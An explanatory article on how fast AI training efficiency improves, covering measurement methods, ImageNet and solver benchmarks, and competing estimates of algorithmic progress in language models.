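# How Fast AI Algorithms Improve on Different Benchmarks and Kinds of Model, and Why

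## What is algorithmic progress, and how is its rate measured?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation, measured in arithmetic operations, needed to train a system to a given level of performance. Chips also get cheaper, and companies buy more of them every year, but those are separate trends. Algorithmic progress comes from better neural network designs, training methods and training data. Data may well account for most of it, which is why Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps statistics on AI models, prefers the term "software progress".

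Published estimates of the rate vary widely. On ImageNet, a long-standing test of image recognition, one well-known measurement found that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy halved every 16 months. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, estimates of the yearly reduction range from about threefold to tenfold or more. Some of this variation probably reflects real differences between fields, and some comes from how people measure progress. Separating the two requires a few definitions.

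### A curve that moves to the left

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimate about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP for AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current wave of neural-network research in 2012. The largest training runs have now likely passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. On ImageNet, a model has to name what is in a photograph, and the score is based on the number of right answers. Older language benchmarks measure how badly a model predicts each next word in a text. This measure is called the loss, and lower is better.

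Now picture a graph with training compute along the bottom, each step to the right meaning ten times more, and performance up the side. Train one design at several sizes and the results lie along a rising curve. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a curve. The one that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D the amount of training data. E is the error that no amount of scaling removes, and the other letters are constants that come out of the fit. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a bigger budget buys more of both and the loss creeps down.

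A better method shifts the whole curve to the left. The horizontal gap between the old and new curves shows how much less compute is needed for the same performance, and the vertical gap shows how much performance improves for the same compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the reduction in compute the access effect, because it lets more people train a model of a given quality. It calls the improvement in performance the performance effect, which benefits everyone, including whoever is already ahead.

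The horizontal gap is called the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to calculate it. The calculation starts with two models trained with the same compute C, one with the improvement and one without. C′ is the estimated compute that the unimproved recipe would have needed to match the improved model's score, and the gain is C′/C. If the improved model does as well as an unimproved one with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

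A measured gain applies only to the benchmark it was measured on. InstructGPT, for example, was an early effort to make a language model follow instructions by training it on human examples and ratings. Davidson and colleagues estimate that its gain was more than 3,900 on following instructions and more than 130 on some other language tests, with no gain on many others.

When the curve is close to a straight line, it is easy to convert one gap into the other. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write capability as k × ln(F) + b, where F is training compute, k is the slope of the line and b is its height. They estimate k from model families, such as the Llama 2 models, whose members share a design and a training recipe but differ in size. New methods that raise b by Δb cut the compute needed for a fixed capability by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With their central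 values, a rise of 0.297 a year and a slope of 0.168, the factor is about 6 a year. With a slope of 0.12, the same rise would give a factor of about 12, so a modest error in the slope can change the estimate a lot.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain since some base year, so it combines both sources of improvement. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimate that it grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiply the 300,000-fold growth in the compute used in the largest AI experiments by a 25-fold gain in the training efficiency of image classifiers. They acknowledge that the estimate is speculative. It applies the efficiency gain from image recognition to all of the largest experiments, which by 2018 included game-playing systems.

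### Halving times and yearly factors

Researchers report the same rate in several units. If the compute needed falls by a factor of G over t months, the halving time is t / log2(G) months, since log2(G) is the number of halvings. A halving time of T months means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year.

| Halving time | Factor per year | Factor over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7 | 13 |
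| 8 months | 2.8 | 180 |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 100,000 |

Small differences between the estimated rates matter because they compound into large ones over five years, as the last column shows.

Percentage growth and logarithmic rates can be confused. Erdil and Besiroglu convert the 16-month halving into growth of about 68% a year, or a factor of 1.68. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a halving time of 8.4 months as a rate of 0.99 per year. This is a natural-logarithm rate, so the yearly factor is e^0.99, or about 2.7. Reading it as 99% growth would give a factor of about 2.

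### Four ways to measure

The most direct approach is to retrain old and new designs and stop each one when it reaches the same score. Hernandez and Brown did this for AlexNet and a series of later image classifiers. They calculated the total operations each network needed to match AlexNet's accuracy by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images processed. This gives a like-for-like comparison on one test, but the result is sensitive to training details. When they made the training steps shrink more smoothly, the measured efficiency of the newer networks often rose two- to fourfold. The method also can't measure progress made before some system reached the chosen score, so it leaves out any computation AlexNet itself saved compared with scaling up the methods of 2011. Hernandez and Brown suspect that such savings are larger than the ones they could observe. For the biggest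 language models, retraining a long series would be too expensive.

A cheaper method is to fit a line to data on existing models. Researchers choose a score, find each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and plot compute against release date. The slope of the line gives the rate of progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, applies this method to language models from 2023 to 2025, using an average of ten benchmarks as the score. The line reflects what developers achieved in practice, including the effects of post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour and reasoning after it has been pre-trained on large amounts of text.

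But few models sit on any one line, so a single unusual one can change its slope. In the full post, the yearly factor is nearly 30,000 at a score of 45 and 2.1 at a score of 50, where the line rests on only two models. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Continued for a year, that rate would be a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. It is more likely that one developer used compute more wastefully than the other than that methods improved that fast.

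Statistical models use all the results, not only those that needed the least compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted the scaling law above, modified so that each parameter and each item of data counts for exponentially more the later the model appeared. The fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. This approach covers long periods and can, at least in principle, separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. It can also estimate how much compute old techniques would have needed to reach results that nobody tried to get with them.

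The model assumes that all laboratories use equally good methods at any given date. If the laboratories with the best methods also train the biggest models, the fit credits compute with some of the gains from those methods, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. The estimate is too high if better methods go with smaller budgets. Epoch AI cites an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower for reasons of this kind, and considers it a serious objection. The fit also can't show which inventions mattered, or whether the gains came from better data or better use of data.

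Experiments can tie a gain to a particular change, which none of the other approaches can do reliably. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer, the network design behind most current language models, and replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent. After each swap, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The separate gains did not simply multiply. Their product predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, an older design for text, but the combined changes gave a 7.9-fold advantage.

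The small size of the models is the bigger concern. The transformers in the scaling experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their gain changes with the amount of compute, so a small experiment can miss most of the gain at larger scales. The total also excludes gains from training data, tokenizers (which split text into pieces) and anything else the experiments did not test.

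### Catching up and moving ahead

"Algorithmic progress" can refer to two quantities, which may differ. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the increase in the best available capability that comes from better methods rather than more compute.

Researchers can observe catch-up progress if they have decent compute figures, but they have to calculate frontier progress because it depends on what the old methods would have achieved with more compute. The approach in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, is roughly to work out how much extra compute the old methods would have needed to produce the observed rise in capability, then subtract the actual growth in compute and attribute the remainder to methods.

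A hypothetical example shows how the two can differ. Suppose that with current methods, every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a score. Model A uses 100 units of compute and scores 50, the best in the world. A year later, its developer releases model B, which uses 400 units and scores 60. In the same month, a small company releases model C, which uses 5 units and scores 50.

Catch-up progress is measured by comparing A with C. The units needed fell from 100 to 5 in a year, a factor of 20, which is a halving time of 2.8 months. Frontier progress is measured by comparing A with B. The old methods would have needed 1,000 units to score 60 and B used 400, so better methods cut the units needed by a factor of 2.5, a halving time of about nine months. If the twentyfold gain had been available to B, its 400 units would have been equivalent to 8,000 with the old methods, and it would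 have scored around 69.

One likely reason it was not available is distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. C could learn from A's answers, but B had no better model to learn from. Epoch AI notes that effective compute works somewhat less well as a measure here, because distillation reduces the compute needed to reach lower levels of capability without raising the highest level that a given budget can reach. Later developers also know that a result is possible, and sometimes how to achieve it.

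Catch-up progress is the measure to use for estimating how soon a small company or a criminal group could train a model as good as today's best, while forecasting the best models themselves requires frontier progress. Quoted ranges tend to mix the two. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, says the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The low end matches the estimate from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which covers only pre-training, up to 2023. The high end is MIRI's figure for catch-up progress since then, including post-training. At least part of the twentyfold gap exists because the two estimates measure different things.

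The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of quantity. In another invented example, a new design appears four years after an old one. To get 60% on a benchmark, the old design needs 8 units of compute and the new one needs 2. That is two halvings in 48 months, or one every 24 months. To get 80%, the old design needs 1,024 units and the new one needs 16, which is six halvings, or one every 8 months. The measured rate is three times as fast at 80% as at 60% because the new design's score rises more with each doubling of compute. If the old design could never reach a given score, the measured rate at that score would be infinite.

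The effect appears in real data, though unevenly. On ImageNet, Erdil and Besiroglu find that the estimated halving time changes little between 60% accuracy (7.7 months) and 80% (6.7 months), then falls to 0.67 months at 88%, close to the best results of the time. Hernandez and Brown, who used thresholds well below the best results, estimated 16 months at one level and 17 at a harder one. Estimates for thresholds near the record therefore seem less reliable.

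Each of these rates was measured for a particular benchmark, performance level and set of models, and the best-documented ones come from tasks that thousands of people had worked on for years. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown left open whether a rate measured on one well-studied benchmark also applies to other tasks, including newer ones and ones that are hard to score. A forecaster who uses such a rate for another task has to assume that it does.

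## How fast did algorithms improve on ImageNet and other long-studied problems?

The first careful measurement of algorithmic progress in neural networks came from image classification. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 an annual contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, and every team trained on the same images and took the same test. The usual score was top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. A trained human gets about 5% wrong. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% for AlexNet in 2012, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest.

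Classifiers clearly got much better. But the error rates don't reveal how much of the improvement came from bigger training budgets.

### Retraining seven years of classifiers

Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy, so that differences in budget would not affect the comparison. Their target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, which AlexNet reached after 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. They compared AlexNet with 15 later designs, from GoogLeNet and VGG (2014) to EfficientNet (2019). For most of these they used public code with its suggested settings, but EfficientNet's developers supplied its figures. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law in its original form (a doubling every two years) would have made chips about 11 times more efficient.

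Savings could come from needing fewer epochs or from doing fewer operations in each one. The designs that held the efficiency record at some point got there by different routes:

| Design | Epochs to reach the target | Operations per epoch (AlexNet = 1) | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 1 | none |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.6 | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 0.74 | 11-fold |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 24 | 0.18 | 21-fold |
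| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 0.18 | 25-fold |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 0.5 | 44-fold |

GoogLeNet needed far fewer epochs than AlexNet, but each epoch took more compute. ShuffleNet needed more epochs than GoogLeNet but used very little compute for each one. EfficientNet reduced both the number of epochs and the compute per epoch.

Some of the best-known designs never held the record for reaching AlexNet's accuracy with the least compute. VGG-11 was ultimately more accurate than AlexNet but used 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's level. ResNet-50 needed almost twice as much as the older GoogLeNet, even though its family won the 2015 contest, so winning did not necessarily mean a design was more efficient.

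Hernandez and Brown worried that the rate would depend heavily on the accuracy they had chosen, so they also measured it at ResNet-50's accuracy, 92.9%. The compute needed to reach that level fell tenfold in four years, halving every 17 months. They were surprised that the two rates were so close, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the second rate is based on only two designs.

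The 44-fold figure also depends on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and stopping there would have cut the measured gain to 30-fold, or a halving about every 18 months. The figure also leaves out the work of inventing a design. EfficientNet came from an architecture search, in which a computer automatically tries many designs, but the comparison counts only the final training run.

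Other choices lower the estimate. Developers tuned the newer designs for final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level quickly. The copy of AlexNet probably started from better initial settings than the original. The estimate also counts operations on lower-precision numbers the same as any others, though they take fewer computing resources. Hernandez and Brown think the figure is more likely too low than too high for the most advanced AI of the time, partly because they saw faster gains in translation and games.

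### Fitting a curve to published results

Erdil and Besiroglu didn't retrain anything. They extended an existing dataset of 124 image classifiers, took each model's accuracy from the paper that introduced it, and estimated its training compute. Their score was top-1 accuracy, where only the model's best guess counts. The equation they fitted, leaving out random error, is

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

where P is the accuracy, C stands for effective compute and D for effective data. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Because the model multiplies the two terms, a shortage of either compute or data holds accuracy down. Effective compute is

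C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

and D has the same form, with the number of training images in place of compute. Algorithmic progress enters through the year. The halving time is log(2) × α_compute/α_year, the time it takes for newer methods to add as much to C as a doubling of compute would.

The estimated time for the compute needed to halve was just under nine months, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, the compute needed would fall tenfold at the slow end of that range and more than ten million-fold at the fast end. The dataset was small, most of the models came from the later years, and quite different settings of the equation fitted almost equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate because they had too little data to tell whether it had changed.

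Erdil and Besiroglu also split the gains in accuracy between algorithms, compute and data. The split depends on the order in which one swaps the old ingredients for the new, since better algorithms get a different amount of credit if they go in before the extra compute than if they go in after it. They therefore averaged over all possible orders, a method known as Shapley values. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, algorithms account for 65% of the gain and compute for 35%. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a much larger and later model, the shares are 42% for algorithms, 44% for compute and 15% for data. For one pair of later models, ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, the algorithms' share is only 25%. So better methods mattered most in the early years, when budgets had not yet grown much. Nearly all of their contribution came from making better use of compute, and the estimated effect on the use of data was too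 small to distinguish from zero.

### Why nine months and not sixteen?

Halving every 16 months gives a 38-fold reduction over seven years, while halving roughly every nine months gives a reduction of about 670-fold.

Hernandez and Brown's choice of an easy target explains little of the difference. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of the difference to it, and they are right that easy targets tend to make progress look slower. But their own equation gives a halving time of under eight months even at 60% top-1 accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's level, and Hernandez and Brown found no faster progress when they raised the target.

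Their other explanation is that software libraries for running neural networks on graphics chips improved a lot after 2012, so anyone who retrains AlexNet today benefits from them. But better libraries mostly save time, and both studies count operations. The improvement could affect the comparison for models whose operations Erdil and Besiroglu had to infer from hours of processor time, but probably not for the rest.

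The gap more likely arose because the two studies measured different things. Hernandez and Brown trained almost every design with much the same recipe and stopped at an accuracy well below what it was built for. Their estimate therefore leaves out most improvements in training recipes and any advantage that appears only at larger scale. Erdil and Besiroglu used published results, which include both. The gap could also be partly chance, since Hernandez and Brown's 16 months lies well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval of 4 to 25 months. The retraining result is firmer, but it covers fewer kinds of improvement.

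The newest classifier in the retraining study dates from 2019, and the curve fit stops in 2022, so neither estimate is evidence of how fast image classifiers have improved since. Forecasters still use both. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes its rate for computer vision from Erdil and Besiroglu, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeats the 44-fold figure.

### Faster and cheaper training

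DAWNBench, a contest launched by a Stanford research group in 2017, measured how long training took and how much it cost. Entrants had to train a classifier to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, almost exactly the ResNet-50 level. According to *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, the organisers' first entries took more than ten days and $1,112.64 of cloud computing. Within months, an entry took 30 minutes. When the contest closed in March 2020, the fastest entry on the leaderboard of Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* took 2 minutes 38 seconds, and the cheapest cost $7.43.

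The cost of training fell about 150-fold in less than two and a half years. Hernandez and Brown, who start from a higher cost of $2,323, give a 184-fold fall for an earlier entry. The number of operations needed to reach the same accuracy fell only tenfold in four years, so most of the saving must have come from newer chips, cheaper cloud services and programs that used the chips more fully. Training times are even harder to interpret, because entrants could shorten them by adding machines. The second-fastest entry ran on 128 graphics processors.

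Some entrants did change the training itself, by using lower-precision numbers, processing more images at a time, or starting with small versions of the images and enlarging them later. Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, reran the leading entries and found that some of the speedups made training less reliable. Of two entries that enlarged the images during training, one reached the target in only four of five runs and the other in only three. The trained models were still about as accurate as a conventionally trained ResNet-50 on 2,864 new photographs from Flickr.

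### Solvers, chess and factoring

Other fields have much longer records. Mixed-integer programming is the problem of finding the best plan under a set of constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send on each route. Companies sell programs called solvers for these problems, and anyone with an old release can compare its speed with a new one's on the same computer. Hernandez and Brown plotted the results of such a test by Robert Bixby, on 1,892 problems from universities and industry. Better software alone doubled the speed every 13 months for 21 years.

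That is faster than the ImageNet rate, but there are reasons to be careful with it. Bixby was the chief executive of Gurobi, which sells one of the solvers, and Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field with faster measured progress over the period. On the other hand, he stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, which made the oldest releases look faster than they were. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites a similar gain of 780,000-fold between 1991 and 2015, or a doubling about every 15 months.

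In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) found a much lower rate of improvement. For each problem, they compared the fastest solver from around 2001 with the fastest from around 2020. Algorithms for problems with a whole-number requirement became about 50 times faster, doubling in speed roughly every three and a half years. Algorithms for linear programs, which have no such requirement, became only nine times faster. Computers became about 20 times faster in the same period.

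Solver progress may really have slowed, because early developers had unused theory to draw on. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes one release that ran almost ten times faster than the previous one after its developers added cutting planes, extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without losing any whole-number ones.

But the method of measurement matters at least as much. A speed-up is a ratio of two finishing times, and old solvers often don't finish. In one standard collection, Koch and colleagues found 149 problems that none of the old solvers could solve within 24 hours, so they consider their average speed-ups considerable underestimates. They also cite an earlier test by Andrea Lodi that directly compared the 1991 and 2007 releases of a single solver. The average speed-up was 68-fold, a doubling every 2.6 years, while Bixby's test, which covered most of the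 same years, found a doubling every 13 months. In Lodi's test, the 1991 release solved only 15% of the problems within the time limit, compared with 67% for the 2007 release.

Gains were also much larger on harder problems. In another test they cite, covering 1997 to 2002, the average gain was about 12-fold, but it was 528-fold on problems that had taken the old solver more than 27 hours. The same pattern appears in solvers for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, examined the SAT competitions of 2007 to 2011. Among industrial and handwritten problems, solving times fell by 9% a year on those that initially took under a second and by 24% a year on those that initially took more than 100 seconds. Her overall figure for SAT is around 10% a year, a rate at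 which solving times take more than six years to halve.

Even so, two decades of better algorithms improved SAT solving about as much as two decades of better hardware did. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which solvers from 2019, running on computers from 1999, solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s did on computers from 2019.

Grace reached a similar conclusion for most of her six fields, where algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and Go programs gained about one stone a year, a step on the game's handicap scale. The largest number that anyone had factored grew by 5.5 digits a year, but the computing power behind the records rose about ten-thousandfold, so the share due to algorithms is unclear. The estimates for chess and Go are also rough, because they depend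 on estimating the gain from faster computers and crediting software with the rest. Grace thought many such figures would be optimistic, since people tend to measure the fields that are doing well.

### The typical algorithm

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) tried to avoid that bias by starting from textbooks. They used 57 textbooks to list 113 algorithm families, each a set of methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They then searched more than 1,137 research papers for improvements. They counted a new method only if it made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with the input size n, for example in proportion to n instead of n².

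About half of the families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone replaced a method whose steps grow exponentially with one that stays manageable. The median depends strongly on the size of the problem:

| Problem size (n) | Median improvement per year | Time to double | Families that outpaced hardware |
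|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 12 years | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 5 years | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 2.8 years | 43% |

Even the slower ImageNet estimate, about 68% a year, is well above these medians, so it is a poor guide to how fast algorithms improve on a typical computing problem.

The comparison is loose, however, because Sherry and Thompson included only methods that guarantee an exact answer, and no one can guarantee that a trained classifier will be right. Their algorithm families also improve in rare, large steps, averaging 1.44 improvements after the original method. One example is finding the run of consecutive entries in a list of n numbers that has the largest sum. The best known method took about n³ steps in 1977 and about n by 1982. For a million numbers, that cut the steps a trillionfold in five years. There has been no further gain of this kind because any method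 has to read the whole list.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes solvers' progress to decades of small improvements in many components, and reports that it is continuing as solvers make better use of graphics chips. Solvers have no single step count to reduce to a limit. Neural network training is more like solvers in this respect, since the network's design, the training recipe and the data can all be improved. That may be why its gains have looked more like a steady trend than a few isolated jumps.

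## How fast is the compute needed for a given language model falling?

The compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3 to 20 each year, according to most estimates. These estimates are higher than those for image classifiers, and they vary more. Older ones are based on how well models predict text, and newer ones on scores on exams and other tasks.

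### Text prediction, 2012 to 2023

The halving time of 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues published in 2024 is still the usual point of comparison. They went through about 200 papers, collected more than 400 language models and tested 25 models themselves. Only 231 models had the score, publication date, parameter count and training data size that the calculation needed. The scores measure how well each model predicted Wikipedia articles (the WikiText benchmarks) or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. Researchers had used these tests for years, so Ho and colleagues could compare models from 2012 with models from 2023.

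In the equation, a model with N parameters published in year Y counts as if it had N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) parameters, where Y₀ is a reference year and α′ is a growth rate. Training data has its own growth rate, β′, and the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every ln 2/(α′ + β′) years.

They tried about 90 versions of this equation. To choose between them, they left out one model at a time, fitted each version to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the missing model's score. The ten best versions together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, so the central figure doesn't depend much on the choice of equation.

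The uncertainty range for the halving time widened between versions of the paper. The first version gave a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year. In the NeurIPS conference version, Ho and colleagues kept the central estimate at about 8 months but gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year. Epoch AI attributes the change to updated data, and lists the range of 2 to 22 months as a 95% interval.

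The estimated rate implies that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues were wary of that figure because their data showed no gain as large as 10,000-fold. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so better methods contributed less than added compute to the growth in effective compute.

The share of the improvement in prediction that comes from better methods also shrank, from 41% between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM to 7% between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3. Erdil and Besiroglu found a similar pattern in image recognition. The rate of algorithmic progress doesn't seem to have fallen, so the likely reason is that compute budgets grew faster. Ho and colleagues tested for a change of pace at each year from 2016 to 2020, and each time they estimated faster progress in the later period,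 though usually only slightly. The transformer itself improved prediction about as much as a sevenfold increase in compute would have (95% interval 3.3 to 46), which equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

### Do better methods go with bigger budgets?

The fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which could throw the rate off in either direction. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out what happens if that is false. His simplified version keeps only the data term:

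ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β_year × (Y − Y₀) − β × ε

Here β measures how fast the loss falls as the dataset grows, and β_year measures how fast it falls with time. The rate of progress is β_year/β. The new term, ε, is how far a developer's methods are above or below the average for their date. Nobody can observe ε, so the fit has to leave it out.

If better-funded developers also have better methods, which seems plausible, the fitted β will be too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. But a developer that can already release the best product after a modest training run has little reason to pay for a huge one. If developers with better methods therefore train on less data, β will be too low and the estimated rate too high.

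Whitfill has one piece of evidence on which error is more likely. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the methods fixed and vary the scale, but about 0.04 in the estimate from Ho and colleagues. If this bias explained the whole difference, the estimated growth rate would be about nine times too high. The yearly factor would be about 1.13 instead of about 3, and the halving time would be about 5.7 years.

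Whitfill calls this very much a first pass, since the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. Whitfill also ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates and a true growth rate of 45% a year. The estimate came out at 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality of methods was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much methods vary between developers, which he had to assume.

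A ninefold error is hard to reconcile with what later models can do. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both used about the same training compute, but the newer one does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. From this, Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. At 1.13 a year, it would have fallen by less than half over the five years. The comparison includes post-training, which the 2024 estimate leaves out, so it can't rule out a smaller bias in that estimate.

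### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Text prediction is a narrow test, and the newer benchmarks rarely last long enough to show a trend. Models often go from failing one to nearly perfect scores within a year or two. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

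where C_m is the capability of the model, D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark and α_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark scores 50%. Because the benchmarks overlap, the fit can compare two models that never took the same test. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year.

Their central estimate, about sixfold a year, depends on how steeply capability rises with compute within a few model families. Three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, met the conditions for inclusion. A second run, which also allowed distilled models, added Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family.

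| Model family used for the slope | Capability gained per unit of ln(compute) | Factor per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 | 7 to 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 (second run) | 0.15 | 8 | 4 to 20 |

A low slope raises the estimate because it means that more of the observed improvement came from better methods, and that old methods would have needed more compute for each unit of improvement. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 figure least because they could not explain its low slope, but they had no good reason to drop it.

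They tried several other calculations:

- Taking the slope from all models at once gave 2.7 a year (95% interval 1.1 to 6.5). This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope includes some of the effect of methods.
- A regression of capability on compute and date gave 20 a year (7 to 40), but it has trouble separating two things that rose together.
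- Following the models with the best methods for their compute, instead of the most capable models, gave 9 a year (3 to 40).
- Direct comparisons of models with similar capability ranged from 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10.

All of these point to fast progress, but twelve Llama models are a thin basis for choosing between 3 and 20.

### Catching up since 2023

The highest well-known estimate is for catch-up progress and comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of MIRI. For each of a series of scores, Scher fitted a line to the record-low compute used to reach that score over time. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted toward the lines he trusted more falls by a factor of 57 a year, which he rounds to 60.

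Much of the gap between 16 and 57 comes from one line, at a score of 45, which implies a fall of nearly 30,000-fold a year. Without it, his weighted average would be about 25.

Critics suspected that a few wasteful models had inflated the estimates. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 both used enormous amounts of compute, which many people think made up for weaker methods. When a wasteful model is the first to reach a score, the next ordinary model to reach it looks like a large gain in efficiency. When Scher reran the analysis without both models, the weighted average fell from a factor of 57 a year to 44, and the median stayed at 16. He also pointed out that the trend lines for scores of 30, 35 and 40, which include neither model, show compute falling by factors of 16 to 26 a year.

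That answers the specific criticism, though a drop from 57 to 44 after removing two models is still large. Other problems are harder to fix. Developers may have tuned later models more closely to the benchmarks. Reasoning models use more compute when they answer, which the training figures don't include. Many of the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are missing because nobody outside those companies has good compute figures for them.

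As a check, Scher compared two Qwen models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with around a tenth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of roughly 40 a year. His own best estimate was a factor of 20 a year, not 60, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

He also predicted that the compute needed for a score of 65 would fall about twentyfold in the year to September 2026. One of his main critics predicted about thirteenfold. They disagreed mostly about how far to trust the method, and both expected catch-up to be much faster than threefold a year.

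### Compute, shared methods and "secret sauce"

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) asked how much of a model's performance comes from compute, how much from methods that spread across the field, and how much from methods particular to one developer. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models. They measured performance by scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and adjusted the scores for lucky guesses.

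They fitted the equation

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c × log₁₀(compute) + δ + ν + ε

where y is the score as a fraction. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which can keep rising as y approaches 1. The term δ depends only on when a model came out, using three periods of nine to twelve months, and ν only on who made it. Whatever is left over, ε, belongs to the individual model.

A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. The log-odds were 0.69 higher for models from the last period than for models from the first with the same compute and developer. A developer would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)) to get that improvement from compute alone. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the shared gain was 11-fold. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so these gains are about 3.5-fold and 4.4-fold a year.

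The yearly rate is less reliable than it looks. The middle period has almost the same coefficient as the last (0.70), so the fit puts the whole MMLU-Pro gain before mid-2024. For the 122 models from ten major developers, the same formula gives only a 2.2-fold gain, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain.

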